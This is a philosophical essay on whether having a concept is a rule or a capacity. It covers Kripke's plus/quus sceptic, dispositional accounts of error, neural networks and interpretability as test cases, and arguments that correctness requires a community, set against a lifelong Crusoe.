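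Castellano takes his version of the regress from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who stated it for languages. If learning a language is learning to obey its rules, and the rules are sentences, then the learner must already understand the language those sentences are in. That language has its own rules, and so on without end. Castellano argues that an inner language of thought doesn't stop the regress. If concepts are rules, the symbols of the inner language come with rules for using them, and the thinker has to grasp those too. Fodor would answer that nobody follows rules in using mental symbols, which occur when the right things cause them. Castellano then asks what distinguishes such a thinker from the cat.

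Another way out is to say that a mind can be directly aware of what a rule demands before it has words for the demand. Sellars gave this position to an imaginary Platonist and found it no better. Becoming aware of what a rule demands is something a person can do well or badly, so it would seem to need rules too. The Platonist has to say that this step needs no rule, but then it is unclear why the mind needed one for DOG.

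Ginsborg answers that people can take a response to be appropriate without having any rule in mind. She calls this primitive normativity. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (Ginsborg, 2011) develops the idea in reply to Saul Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that any fact about a person settles which rule she has been following. Ginsborg's main example is a child who has just learnt to count by twos. The child says "42" after "40" without hesitating, and an adult asks whether she shouldn't have said "43".

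If the child learnt to count by twos from addition problems, she can reply that her rule was to add two each time and that 40 and 2 make 42. But she may have learnt by joining in as other people recited "2, 4, 6, 8", while they encouraged or corrected her. She might then have no idea what "40 plus 2" means, and be unable to say what her going from 40 to 42 has in common with her going from 38 to 40. Ginsborg thinks that this child could still be surprised and puzzled by the adult's question, and could insist that "42" comes next, or fits what she was doing. The child is then claiming that "42" is what she ought to say after the numbers she has already said, and this claim can't rest on a rule because she has none to support it.

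On Ginsborg's account, as Castellano reports it, having a concept such as RED is being disposed to pick out red things and to take doing so as appropriate in light of one's earlier responses. Similarly, after meeting a few dogs, a child calls a new one "dog" and takes this to be right, given what she called the others. She doesn't need to understand a rule about dogs to do that. The regress never starts, because this sense of appropriateness comes before any grasp of the rule. It also distinguishes the person from the cat when both look at Lassie, provided that the cat lacks it.

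Critics have asked whether this modest requirement is enough. *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Primitive Normativity* (2019) objects, among other things, that Ginsborg wrongly rejects the idea that a speaker's understanding of an expression guides her use of it. We ordinarily suppose that Anne calls Rex a dog because she understands the word "dog". On Ginsborg's account, Anne has a tendency to call him that and a sense that it is right, but no prior understanding that leads her to do it. This is a real drawback, but it is hard to see how anyone could avoid it entirely, because the regress arises from insisting that understanding must always come first.

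In *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, Tim Thornton considers whether Ginsborg's idea could help explain how children acquire concepts while learning a first language. Philosophers who refuse to explain meaning in simpler terms have trouble describing the stage at which a child is acquiring concepts but has none yet. Those who appeal to mental representations have to answer Fodor's argument that nobody could learn a first language. A child who cares whether "42" is right but can't say what makes it right could plausibly be at this intermediate stage.

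The child's confidence doesn't make "42" right, since another child might be just as sure of "43". Ginsborg holds that "42" really is appropriate after the numbers the child has recited, whatever anyone meant by them, which is a much stronger claim than that it seems appropriate to the child. Castellano doesn't think that a thinker needs a sense of appropriateness or any other awareness of norms, however primitive. He proposes to explain basic cases of following a rule through the thinker's dispositions concerning error.

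### The rule and the ability to follow it

Someone who thinks concepts are rules can still explain having a concept in terms of capacities. The concept DOG is then a rule, and having it is the ability to follow that rule. Castellano defends this combination, using a formula borrowed from Sellars. He says that concepts come before abilities in the order of being, because abilities need standards. In the order of knowing, he says, abilities come first, because we learn what a concept is by acquiring and studying the abilities that go with it.

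This compatibilist option has clear attractions. Anne and Sarah share DOG because they follow the same rule, however different their brains and their beliefs about dogs may be. The vet still has the concept while asleep because she retains the ability. The walker misapplies a rule that she follows on other occasions, which is one of the three possibilities Hommen describes.

The rule itself is harder to specify. Castellano sorts concepts into three groups. Observational concepts such as RED are rules for telling things apart in perception, and logical concepts such as AND are rules for formal inference. Empirical concepts, as he calls them, are rules for inferences that depend on what the concepts are about. He describes DOG, for example, as a rule for inferring ANIMAL, MAMMAL, BARKING and other concepts from an observational concept of a dog. But some dogs never bark, and someone who knows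 this and declines to infer that a silent dog barks is not misusing DOG. Castellano could drop BARKING from the list and keep ANIMAL, but then he needs a principle for deciding which inferences belong to the rule. Fodor argued that the capacity account needs such a principle too, and treating the inferences as rules does not provide one.

The arthritis patient raises a different difficulty. He thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, so he can't reliably follow the rule for ARTHRITIS, yet he has the concept. A compatibilist can say that he follows the rule well enough in other cases, such as judgements about his wrists. Or she can say that a person may be bound by a rule he is partly unable to follow, as a new chess player is bound by the rule about castling before he has mastered it. The second reply fits the case better, but it makes having a concept depend partly on which standard applies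 to the patient, and not just on what he can do.

Compatibilists also have to say what following a rule involves. If someone follows the rule for DOG whenever she can sort, infer and combine as the six tests require, then a capacity theorist can accept everything compatibilists say about having concepts, and they disagree only about what to call a concept. If following the rule takes more than that, a thinker could pass all six tests and still lack DOG. Ginsborg requires a sense that one's responses are appropriate, which a child can have before she can give reasons. Hommen requires that one understand the rule and intend to act on it, and many two-year-olds who point at dogs and say "dog" probably don't meet that requirement.

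## The problem of error: whether a capacity can fix what counts as a mistake

A capacity theorist still has to explain why the walker who takes a fox for a dog at dusk has misapplied DOG, rather than correctly applied some broader concept. Saul Kripke gave this difficulty its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it had struck him, without endorsing it. His main example comes from arithmetic, where nobody disputes which answers are right.

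### 68 + 57

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Everybody has some limit of this kind, and 57 keeps the example small. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she works it out and says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quaddition:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

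Jones's past answers can't refute the sceptic, because addition and quaddition give the same result for every sum she has done. The sceptic accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, she denies only that "plus", as Jones used it, meant addition. She also grants Jones a perfect memory and full knowledge of her own mind and behaviour. So she is asking what could make it true that Jones meant addition, not how Jones could know it. Kripke calls the sceptic's hypothesis "absolutely wild", but he says that if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. If no fact made it true that Jones meant addition in the past, no fact makes it true that she means it now, and the same goes for everyone else.

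Jones might reply that she learnt a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the two heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" Jones meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can reinterpret any further instruction Jones gives in the same way.

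The puzzle extends beyond numbers. Call an animal a dox if it is either a dog born before 2100 or a fox born later. Every animal correctly called a dog so far is also a dox, so past judgements fit DOX as well as they fit DOG.

### Why dispositions seem to fall short

A capacity theorist can reply that Jones was disposed to say 125 all along. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but she would have said 125 if they had. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and Jones's dispositions likewise cover far more sums than she has done.

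Kripke objects that Jones's dispositions still don't cover enough cases. Some numbers are so long that she would die before anyone finished reading them out to her, so she has no disposition to give their sums. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that agrees with addition on every pair of numbers she could handle but gives 5 for the rest.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who never carries and so says that 19 + 19 is 28. If what he means by "plus" is whatever function matches his answers, he means addition without carrying and 28 is right, even though we want to say that he is adding badly. A theorist who wants to exclude Smith's mistakes before identifying the function from his answers must already know which function he means, because that determines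 which answers are mistakes.

Kripke's last complaint is that dispositions concern what people will do, when the question was what they should do. If Jones means addition, she should say 125 even if she is so tired that she will say 115. Kripke thought almost all the objections to dispositions came down to this one.

### A network with a perfect score

Suppose an engineer trains a small neural network to add, using every ordered pair of whole numbers from 0 to 56 and their sums. After training, the network answers all 3,249 pairs correctly, whether the task is addition or quaddition, because the two functions give the same answers for them. The only other inputs to the training were the starting weights and an algorithm that reduces error. An engineer who had wanted quaddition would have run the same program on the same data and ended up with the same network.

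Testing the network on pairs held back from training wouldn't distinguish addition from Kripke's function, since the numbers in those pairs are also below 57. The engineer could add "68 + 57 = 125" to the data, but that would rule out only Kripke's function, not one that departs from addition at 1,000.

Suppose the engineer trains three networks from different starting weights and asks each for 68 + 57. One gives 125, another gives 5 and the third gives 97. Even 97 is plausible, because no network in this example has ever had to produce a number above 112. If the engineer wanted addition, 5 and 97 are wrong, and if she wanted quaddition, 125 and 97 are wrong. But if a network computes whatever function matches its outputs, none of the three has made a mistake.

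Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the example to language models. They report that the models they tested added almost perfectly when the numbers had no more digits than those in training, but collapsed on longer numbers. They say the problem of plus and quus predicts this result. But Kripke's sceptic makes no predictions about what anyone will answer, and her question would be just as hard to answer about a model that added hundred-digit numbers without error. Describing the models' answers for longer numbers as a collapse also assumes that they were supposed to be adding.

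In another experiment, which is more useful here, they gave models a step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with a correct sequence of steps. At 35 digits it got 39 right. Correct answers can therefore be weak evidence about the procedure that produced them, so it is natural to look at the mechanism instead.

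### What counts as a breakdown

Kripke considered this move for machines in a long footnote in his book and then in a 1984 lecture, where he spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. The lecture, which Burgess (2016) describes in *Kripke on Functionalism*, criticized functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, as a step in a program is, whatever the hardware.

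A program for multiplication is abstract, but any machine that runs it is made of parts that wear out. Burgess illustrates the problem with "nultiplication", a function that gives the product for numbers below some N and zero otherwise, where N is larger than the number of particles in the visible universe. Everything a real machine will ever do fits both functions. Kripke argues that we can't rule out nultiplication by saying the machine would always give the product if it didn't break down, because physics has no such property as breaking down. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program we take it to be running. A gear that sticks at a certain point is a fault if the machine is for multiplying, but may be essential if it is for some other function.

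We rarely notice this because we usually know what machines are for. A customer whose pocket calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57 will take it back to the shop. If a philosopher had ordered the same device to demonstrate quaddition to her students, it would be working correctly. Kripke asks us to imagine an object that has just fallen from the sky, with no maker to consult. He thinks the brain is in the same position for anyone who doesn't believe that a god designed it and told us why.

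That comparison is open to dispute. Burgess supports it by distinguishing function as activity from function as purpose. An artificial heart is for pumping blood because an engineer designed it to, whereas a natural heart, on his view, pumps blood but has no purpose. Many philosophers of biology think that natural selection gives a natural heart a purpose too, and some explain mental error in the same way. But Kripke's point about physical description doesn't depend on the comparison. Someone who knew the position of every atom in the calculator, but nothing about who made it or how it came to exist, would not know from that alone whether it was broken.

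The engineer built her network to add, so in a plain sense 5 is the wrong answer. But it is wrong by her standard, just as the calculator's 5 is wrong by its manufacturer's.

### Reading the circuit

Neural networks are easier to examine than brains, since an engineer can inspect every weight. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) is an early and unusually complete example of such work. It explains how a small network did modular addition, which is like addition on a clock face. This clock had 113 hours, so 68 + 57 came to 12. The researchers trained the network on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible questions. It first memorised those and did badly on the rest, and only much later answered the rest correctly.

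By then the network was treating numbers as angles. It represented each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combined two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For each candidate answer c, it then in effect calculated cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is right. It did this with several values of w, so that a wrong candidate that scored almost as high as the right one for one value would fall further behind for the others. When the researchers removed these components from the network's activity, the network could no longer do the task, while removing other components did little harm.

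This is real progress against Kripke's sceptic. If a network were going to start answering 5 once the numbers reached 57, some part of it would have to respond differently to large numbers, and a researcher could look for that part. Two networks that have answered every question so far identically can still have different weights, and the weights determine how each will answer new questions. A capacity theorist should welcome this, because she never had to identify a capacity with past performances and can appeal to whatever in the thinker produces them.

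Modular addition also avoids the problem of finitude, because a network can answer all 12,769 questions, but it doesn't avoid the problem of error. Suppose a fault in the computer's memory alters a few weights, and the network now gives 5 for 68 + 57. A researcher who had never seen the original network could describe the new circuit just as accurately as Nanda and colleagues described theirs. She would have no reason to call it damaged unless she assumed that the network was meant to do modular addition.

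The weights also don't settle what the symbols stand for. A slide rule adds lengths, but engineers used it to multiply numbers because of how its makers had spaced the marks. Similarly, suppose the network's symbol for n stood for the remainder when 4<sup>n</sup> is divided by 227. Those remainders repeat every 113 steps, so the network would be multiplying, with no change to its weights. Burgess allows for this when he notes that, strictly speaking, a malfunction is relative both to a program and to a way of interpreting the machine as running it.

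### Good conditions and better dispositions

Most defenders of dispositions reply that the only dispositions that count are those Jones would show in ideal conditions. Kripke anticipated this reply and objected to two ways of defining those conditions. If they are defined physically, for example as Jones having a vastly larger brain and a life long enough for any sum, nobody knows what she would say, and enlarging her brain might drive her mad. If they are defined as conditions in which she could carry out her intentions, she would give the sum only if she intended to add, which is what the sceptic asked us to establish.

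Simon Blackburn thinks Kripke makes dispositions too limited. A glass is disposed to break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, even though it would crumble long before it got there. Jones likewise has dispositions about enormous numbers, because she would reach their sums by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use. Paul Boghossian replies that the glass would still be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas Jones would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

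Boghossian's reply works better for some tasks than for others. In his lecture, Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add but can't multiply. If the digits arrive one column at a time from the right, it only has to remember whether to carry. With ten possible digits in each of the two rows, and either a carry or none, there are 200 cases, and Jones has a disposition for each. She can add longer numbers with the same brain, given more time and paper. But any real adder will eventually make a mistake or wear out, and the sceptic can then say that the mistake is part of the function. So for addition, at least, the problem of finitude becomes the problem of error.

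Jared Warren, whose account of dispositions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, also thinks the problem of error is the one to solve. He proposes that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in normal situations, and he defines "stable" and "normal" without mentioning what she means. A situation is normal if nothing is interfering with her thinking, such as alcohol, exhaustion or something she has inhaled. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of her other answers to her correct sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions.

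The encyclopedia's objection is that Jones could satisfy all this and still mean some other function, so that every time she gave the sum, her answer would be wrong. That seems to ask too much. If Warren is right about what it is to mean addition, Jones means addition because she is clear-headed and reliably gives sums, and nothing further has to rule out the alternatives one by one. Smith is a harder case for Warren, because he is sober and well rested but never carries. On Warren's account he isn't making mistakes, and neither is the walker if she is wide awake when she sees the fox.

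A better reply considers more of Smith's dispositions. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections only work against theories that tie each expression to a single disposition, and that a theory which considers all of a speaker's dispositions together can withstand them. Smith says that 19 + 19 is 28. But if he counts two heaps of 19 marbles, he gets 38, and when he notices the conflict he withdraws the 28. Similarly, the walker says "dog", goes closer and takes it back. Castellano makes a related proposal when he suggests that following a rule ultimately depends on dispositions concerning error. This approach fits the capacity account well, since that account already requires several capacities that affect one another.

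People's dispositions to withdraw their answers don't fully determine what counts as a mistake, because people also withdraw correct answers, for instance when a confident friend contradicts them. Some dispositions must therefore count more than others, and a theorist has to say which ones without selecting them because they lead to the right answer.

David Lewis offered a way to decide between addition and quaddition. To add, he said, is to go on in the same way when the numbers get big, while to quadd is to start doing something different. Nothing in Jones amounts to an intention to do something different, so she means addition. Lewis supported this with a theory that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that more natural properties are easier to mean. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.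 It is also odd that Jones should know at once what she means by "plus" if her meaning depends partly on the structure of the universe. Burgess admits that he can respond to the idea only with incredulity.

Lewis's proposal is more plausible for DOG. Dogs share an ancestry and anatomy that foxes seen at dusk do not, which gives us a reason, independent of the walker's habits, to prefer DOG to the broader concept. With a network, a researcher can also sometimes check whether anything inside it switches to a different rule. Naturalness may well help fix what counts as an error, but it is hard to believe that it does so without some contribution from how the thinker uses the concept.

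### Whether correctness implies an "ought"

Even a perfect match between Jones's dispositions and addition would not satisfy Kripke if meaning addition is essentially a matter of what she ought to say. Boghossian provided a short argument that meaning does involve an "ought", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) calls the simple argument. It starts from a claim that almost nobody denies:

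If "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

It concludes:

If "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply it to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

In *Semantic Normativity* (2001), Åsa Wikforss denies that a word's meaning implies that speakers ought to apply it to all and only the things it is true of. If "horse" means horse, the word is true only of horses, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to apply it only to horses. Suppose a farmer tells a horse thief that the animals in her barn are cows. She has deliberately applied "cow" incorrectly, and she may have done exactly what she ought to do. She still means cow by "cow", since otherwise she wouldn't be lying. Taken literally, such a rule would also oblige a speaker to call every green thing green, including leaves she will never see.

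Some defenders of the "ought" weaken it to meet these cases. Daniel Whiting holds that meaning gives speakers permission to apply a word correctly and an obligation not to apply it incorrectly, and that other considerations can override both. On his view, the farmer had an obligation not to say "cow", but the danger to her horses outweighed it. But an obligation not to lie to a thief seems to come more from honesty than from what "cow" means.

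Anandi Hattiangadi argues that any "ought" we can derive from correctness depends on the speaker's wish to tell the truth or to communicate, just as you ought to heat a hut if you want to make it habitable. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss similarly argue that we can understand correctness without prescriptions. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* presents both arguments together.

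The critics have the better case, and Kripke may not have disagreed with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he said in a seminar in 2021 that he had only ever had a conditional "ought" in mind. On that reading, Jones should say 125 if she wants to be faithful to what she meant by "plus", but we need not assume that the word itself obliges her to. This is close to the claim Ginsborg calls weak, that norms govern the use of concepts without being what concepts are.

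This makes the capacity theorist's task easier, because she doesn't have to derive an obligation from a tendency. She still has to explain why 28 is an incorrect answer to the question Smith was trying to answer. Kripke thought that the problems of finitude and error reduced to the problem about "should". If the critics are right, it is more accurate to say that the problem about "should" reduces to the problem of error, because what Jones should say to be faithful to her meaning depends on which answers are correct.

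Nothing so far has involved other people. Kripke's own solution appeals to Jones's agreement with a community, but this additional step needs its own argument. A community, like an individual, has done only finitely many sums, and all its members can share a mistake. Other candidates for what makes an answer incorrect include Lewis's natural properties, Jackman's network of dispositions and the functions that selection may give to states of the brain. Boghossian adds the possibility that facts about what people think can't be explained in other terms, which Kripke called desperate and dismissed rather quickly. Each of these has difficulties, but if any of them works, a woman who had lived alone all her life could still be mistaken about whether an animal was a fox.

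## The argument that correctness requires a community

Suppose a woman who has lived alone on an island since birth takes a fox for a dog. Philosophers call such a person a lifelong Crusoe. Unlike Defoe's castaway, who spoke English before his shipwreck, she has never learnt anything from anyone. Most people would say she has made a mistake, but defenders of the community account deny it, because nobody is there to correct her.

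Their argument runs as follows.

1. When a thinker applies a concept, she applies it correctly or incorrectly.
2. So there must be a difference between an application that is correct and one that only seems correct to her.
3. A thinker on her own cannot sustain that difference.
4. Correction by other people can sustain it.
5. Therefore, having concepts requires a community.

Few philosophers dispute premises 1 and 2. Together with premise 3, they imply that Crusoe has no concepts. Premise 4 blocks the conclusion that nobody has any concepts, which would follow if other people couldn't sustain the difference either. So the argument works only if other people provide something that nothing in Crusoe's own life could provide.

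"Sustain" is vague, and defenders of the argument have meant different things by it. Some think a community makes certain applications correct. Others think it gives people grounds for calling an application correct, or that thinkers come to realise they could be wrong by dealing with other people. An objection can refute one of these claims without refuting the others.

Much of the debate concerns words, but the arguments also apply to concepts. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Boghossian observes that Kripke's sceptic relies only on features of content. The sceptic's argument therefore applies to anything that has content, including thoughts.

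### A diary that only its owner can understand

The best-known example used to support premise 3 comes from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A man has a sensation, writes "S" in his diary and resolves to write "S" again whenever the sensation returns. Nobody else can know what the sensation is, and he can't explain "S" in other words. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct", and concludes that it makes no sense to talk about correctness here. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reconstructs this as an argument from the premise that any possible language must distinguish what is right from what seems right.

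On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, Wittgenstein doubted whether the man had established anything that he could go on to remember or forget. Readers often take the problem to be that the man might misremember his sensation, but people can also misremember what a public word means, and nobody concludes that public words are meaningless. Suppose he writes "S" on Monday and again on Tuesday. If on Tuesday he means "the kind of sensation I am having now", his entry can't be false, because the same sensation gives the entry its meaning and makes it true. If he means "the kind I had on Monday", then something he did on Monday must have settled which later sensations would count. But all he did on Monday was attend to a sensation and make a mark, and remembering this vividly doesn't settle which later sensations count. Wittgenstein compares relying on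 such a memory to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check its reports.

In a later passage, the man finds that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now tell from the sensation that his blood pressure is up, and he can be wrong about this. But "S" is no longer private, since anyone who followed the readings could learn what it is for. It also no longer matters whether his sensation is really the same each time.

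But the man could own a manometer and live alone. In the original example, he had nothing independent of his own impressions to check his diary entries against. Crusoe doesn't have that problem, because the fox exists independently of her impressions. The diary example therefore supports the claim that other people must be *able* to understand a thinker's standards, but it gives no reason to think that those people must exist.

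Wittgenstein's commentators disagree about which of these claims he accepted. Norman Malcolm thought language must actually be social, while Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought it need only be potentially social. The encyclopedia suggests that the texts allow for both. Chess is essentially a game for two, but people can play it against themselves so long as solitary games aren't the standard case, and language might be essentially social in the same way. If so, Crusoe is an unusual but possible language-user, and premise 3 is false of her.

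### Correctness as agreement

Kripke's solution requires an actual community. Having argued that no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition and not quaddition by "plus", he asks when people are entitled to say that she means addition. Her neighbour may say so if her answers usually agree with those he is inclined to give, and he may say that she has made a mistake when one of her answers differs from his. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the parallel case of "green", where we judge that a speaker means green because she uses the word as we do. Kripke thinks that if we consider Jones by herself, we can say only that she answers as she is inclined to, so we couldn't say that she should have answered differently.

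Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that this can't show that every possible language must be communal, as Kripke wanted. Kripke describes when people actually credit one another with meanings. Even if the description is accurate, it implies only that our language is communal. To extend the conclusion to every possible language, he would need an account of what meaning consists in, and he has already said that there isn't one.

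Boghossian also doubts that the description is accurate. He proposes that we may instead say Jones means addition if she has answered most of the questions put to her so far with the sum. This condition refers only to Jones. Kripke can't object that it takes the meaning of "sum" for granted, because he himself uses ordinary language to describe our practices, and his sceptic never doubted the facts of arithmetic.

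Kripke's condition even seems to depend on Boghossian's. Suppose the neighbour is drunk or senile, and knows that his arithmetic has become unreliable. It would be absurd for him to insist that Jones agree with him before he credits her with addition. So we have to add that her answers must agree with his when he is adding correctly. But then comparing her answers with his is only an indirect way of checking whether hers are correct, and we could leave him out. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Kripke's solution, since it starts from how people actually treat one another's mistakes.

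A bolder view is that a community's agreement makes an answer correct. Crispin Wright defended this view in a 1980 book, writing that "for the community itself there is no authority, so no standard to meet", but he seems to have given it up later. Wright (1984) doubts whether Kripke's solution is coherent, because if no statement about meaning reports a fact, it soon follows that no other statement does either, including the sceptic's conclusion.

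If agreement is the standard of correctness, a mistake that nearly everyone makes counts as correct. Boghossian imagines a cow that looks very like a horse on a dark night. If it deceives him, it will also deceive 17,000 people with eyes like his. Likewise, if nearly everyone would take this fox for a dog at dusk, then on the bold view it is correct to call it a dog, and the whole community has the concept DOG-OR-FOX-AT-DUSK. A defender might count only what people would say up close in daylight. But that requires selecting which of the community's dispositions matter, and if we know how to do that, we can select from Crusoe's dispositions in the same way.

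Communal dispositions are also finite, like individual ones. A million people have done far more sums than Jones, but some numbers are too long for any of them to add, so the sceptic only has to choose a rival to addition that gives different answers for those numbers. Perhaps we may ignore the limits of human lifespans when we say what people are disposed to do, and Boghossian thought in 1989 that Kripke had not shown otherwise. But if we may do this for a community, we may do it for Crusoe too.

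The last two objections don't apply to Kripke, because he never said that agreement makes answers correct. He even conceded that people with a different way of life might use the word "agreement" in a quus-like way. But without the claim that agreement makes answers correct, he has no argument against Crusoe.

### Learning that one can be wrong

Other philosophers accept that Crusoe's judgement is false because of the fox, but ask how she could have understood that it might be false.

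D. W. Hamlyn holds that to have the concept of a dog is to know what it is for something to be a dog, and that a person can know this more or less fully and be partly mistaken about it. He infers that there must be a correct understanding, which is objective and which other people can share. He concludes that nobody can have an understanding of their own without at some point taking part in a public one. But an understanding that other people can share may be one that nobody else does share. A map of Crusoe's island may be accurate or inaccurate, and any sailor could learn to read it, even if no sailor ever lands there.

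Donald Davidson gave two arguments that are harder to answer, one of which concerns surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, put my hand in and find nothing. According to Davidson, I am surprised because I realise that my belief was false, and I can realise this only if I have the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on my beliefs. As Parellada (2021) sets out in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, Davidson then argued that to have any beliefs, a creature must know that beliefs can be false. It therefore needs the concept of belief, which Davidson thought only creatures with language have.

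Davidson's other argument concerns how a thought comes to be about a particular thing. A child says "dog" when she sees Rex. Rex causes her to say it, but so do the light he reflects and the pattern on her retina, and her responses alone don't settle which of these she is talking about. Suppose her mother also sees Rex and notices how the child responds. The chains of causes leading to their two responses meet at Rex. Davidson called this triangulation. It also allows for error, because once mother and child have come to expect the same response from each other, a difference between them raises the question of which one is wrong.

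Triangulation is a plausible account of how children learn what words are for, but it is less clear that it requires two people. Crusoe can see a dog, hear it and walk round to its other side. The patterns on her retina change completely as she walks, and the sounds reach her by another route, but all these causal chains lead back to the dog, as they would with two observers. If the thing that looked like a dog makes a noise like a fox, she has to resolve a disagreement between what she saw and what she hears.

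In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, Pettit gives the most detailed account of how a community helps creatures follow rules. He imagines creatures like us, whom he calls humanoids, and asks how they might come to follow rules they can't define.

At first they respond to patterns as animals do. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors, whatever their colour. On Pettit's generous view of belief, the pigeon then believes of each such door that it is triangular. But it has no thoughts about triangles in general, so it can't try to keep track of them.

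The humanoids also hunt and gather together. To propose hunting a certain kind of animal, a humanoid must have thoughts about that kind and expect the others to have them too. Signs are useful here, so the humanoids begin to call one kind of animal "tigroo". Pettit thinks this still falls short of following a rule. Suppose one humanoid says "tigroo" and another refuses to. They may be puzzled, but they can give up the hunt and go their separate ways. Each has been following at most the rule of saying "tigroo" whenever she is inclined to believe that a tigroo is there. Pettit calls this a solipsistic rule, and nobody who tries to follow it can fail.

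Teaching changes this, because a teacher and a pupil assume that there is one kind of animal they are both trying to pick out. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so they look for an explanation, such as distance, bad light or poor eyesight. If they can't find one, they ask other people, and whoever is in the minority usually gives way. She does so because the majority's judgement is good evidence about the animal, since one person is more likely to have poor eyesight than everyone else is, and not because she wants to fit in. In this way the humanoids learn to treat their own inclinations as generally reliable but open to distortion.

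Because Pettit treats the majority as evidence, he can allow that everybody might be wrong. He mentions a recent suggestion that people have evolved to be more sensitive to violet and that earlier generations missed it. This would explain why violet began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s. Pettit's account is a clear improvement on the view that agreement makes answers correct.

But Pettit grants in a footnote that a humanoid might manage to follow rules alone. She might notice that her responses vary, work out what sometimes interferes with them, and try to track whatever property shows up when nothing interferes. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely, and adds that the property might be peculiar to her. Premise 3 was supposed to rule out solitary rule-following altogether. Pettit gives a good explanation of how creatures like us probably came to follow rules, but it doesn't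 show that Crusoe couldn't follow them alone.

### Keeping score

In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, Robert Brandom (2018) starts from what people do when they make claims. On his account, to claim something is to commit oneself to it, and other people may always ask what entitles the speaker to that commitment. Understanding a claim is knowing what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

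Brandom calls this tracking "scorekeeping". Suppose Anne points across a field at dusk and says, "That's a dog." Sarah records Anne as committed to the claim that it is a dog, and therefore that it is an animal and not a fox. She may also judge that Anne isn't entitled to the claim, because Anne couldn't tell from so far away. Sarah has better eyesight and thinks the animal is a fox. In her score for Anne, she therefore distinguishes what Anne thinks is correct from what she herself thinks really is correct. Anne keeps a score for Sarah in the same way.

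On this theory, no score is official, not even the community's. Each scorekeeper can think that everyone else is mistaken, so Brandom, like Pettit, avoids making the majority infallible. He doesn't explain correctness in terms of anything more basic, since people can also keep score well or badly.

Crusoe could keep score by herself, for example by scratching a mark on a rock to record that a dog drinks at the stream, and crossing it out when she finds a fox there. Followers of Brandom reply that she hasn't really committed herself to anything, because she can let herself off whenever she likes, just as a promise doesn't bind someone who can cancel it at will. This is a good point about commitment, but it doesn't apply to correctness, because she can't choose which animal drinks at the stream. She perhaps needs other people to hold her responsible for her judgement, but it was already false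 without them.

### Crusoe among the foxes

Suppose Crusoe keeps hens and has tamed some of the island's wild dogs to guard them. One evening she mistakes a fox for one of her dogs and lets it pass. In the morning two hens are missing, and the tracks by the hen-house are too narrow to be a dog's. Over the next few months she learns to wait until she sees an animal's tail before letting it pass at dusk. She now has a use for the distinction between what seemed right at dusk and what was right, and she learnt to make it from her dealings with the animals.

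Someone may object that her verdict in the morning is only another thing that seems right to her. It is, but the same is true when other people correct her. If a visitor told her "That was a fox", she would have to hear him properly, understand him and decide whether to believe him, and his judgement would be one that seemed right to him. If a further impression can never help, a hundred people's impressions can't help either. Wittgenstein's newspaper example shows why some do help. Several copies of one paper can't confirm its report because they all come from the same press, but the tracks and the missing hens are more like reports from different papers.

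Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, raises the subtler worry that the words of a Crusoe who talked to himself might drift without his noticing. His mark for dogs could gradually come to cover foxes too. But whole languages drift as well. "Deer" once meant any animal, and English speakers today aren't making a mistake when they refuse to call a badger a deer. A community slows drift, because its members have to drift together, and old books or old people may remind them how they used to speak. These are real advantages, but a community differs from Crusoe here only in degree.

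The world also gives Crusoe less information about her mistakes than a person could. She can infer from the missing hens that something she believed was wrong, but not whether her mistake was "that's one of my dogs" or "my dogs don't take hens". A visitor could tell her that it was a fox. Without one, she can still find out by setting a trap or sitting up the following night.

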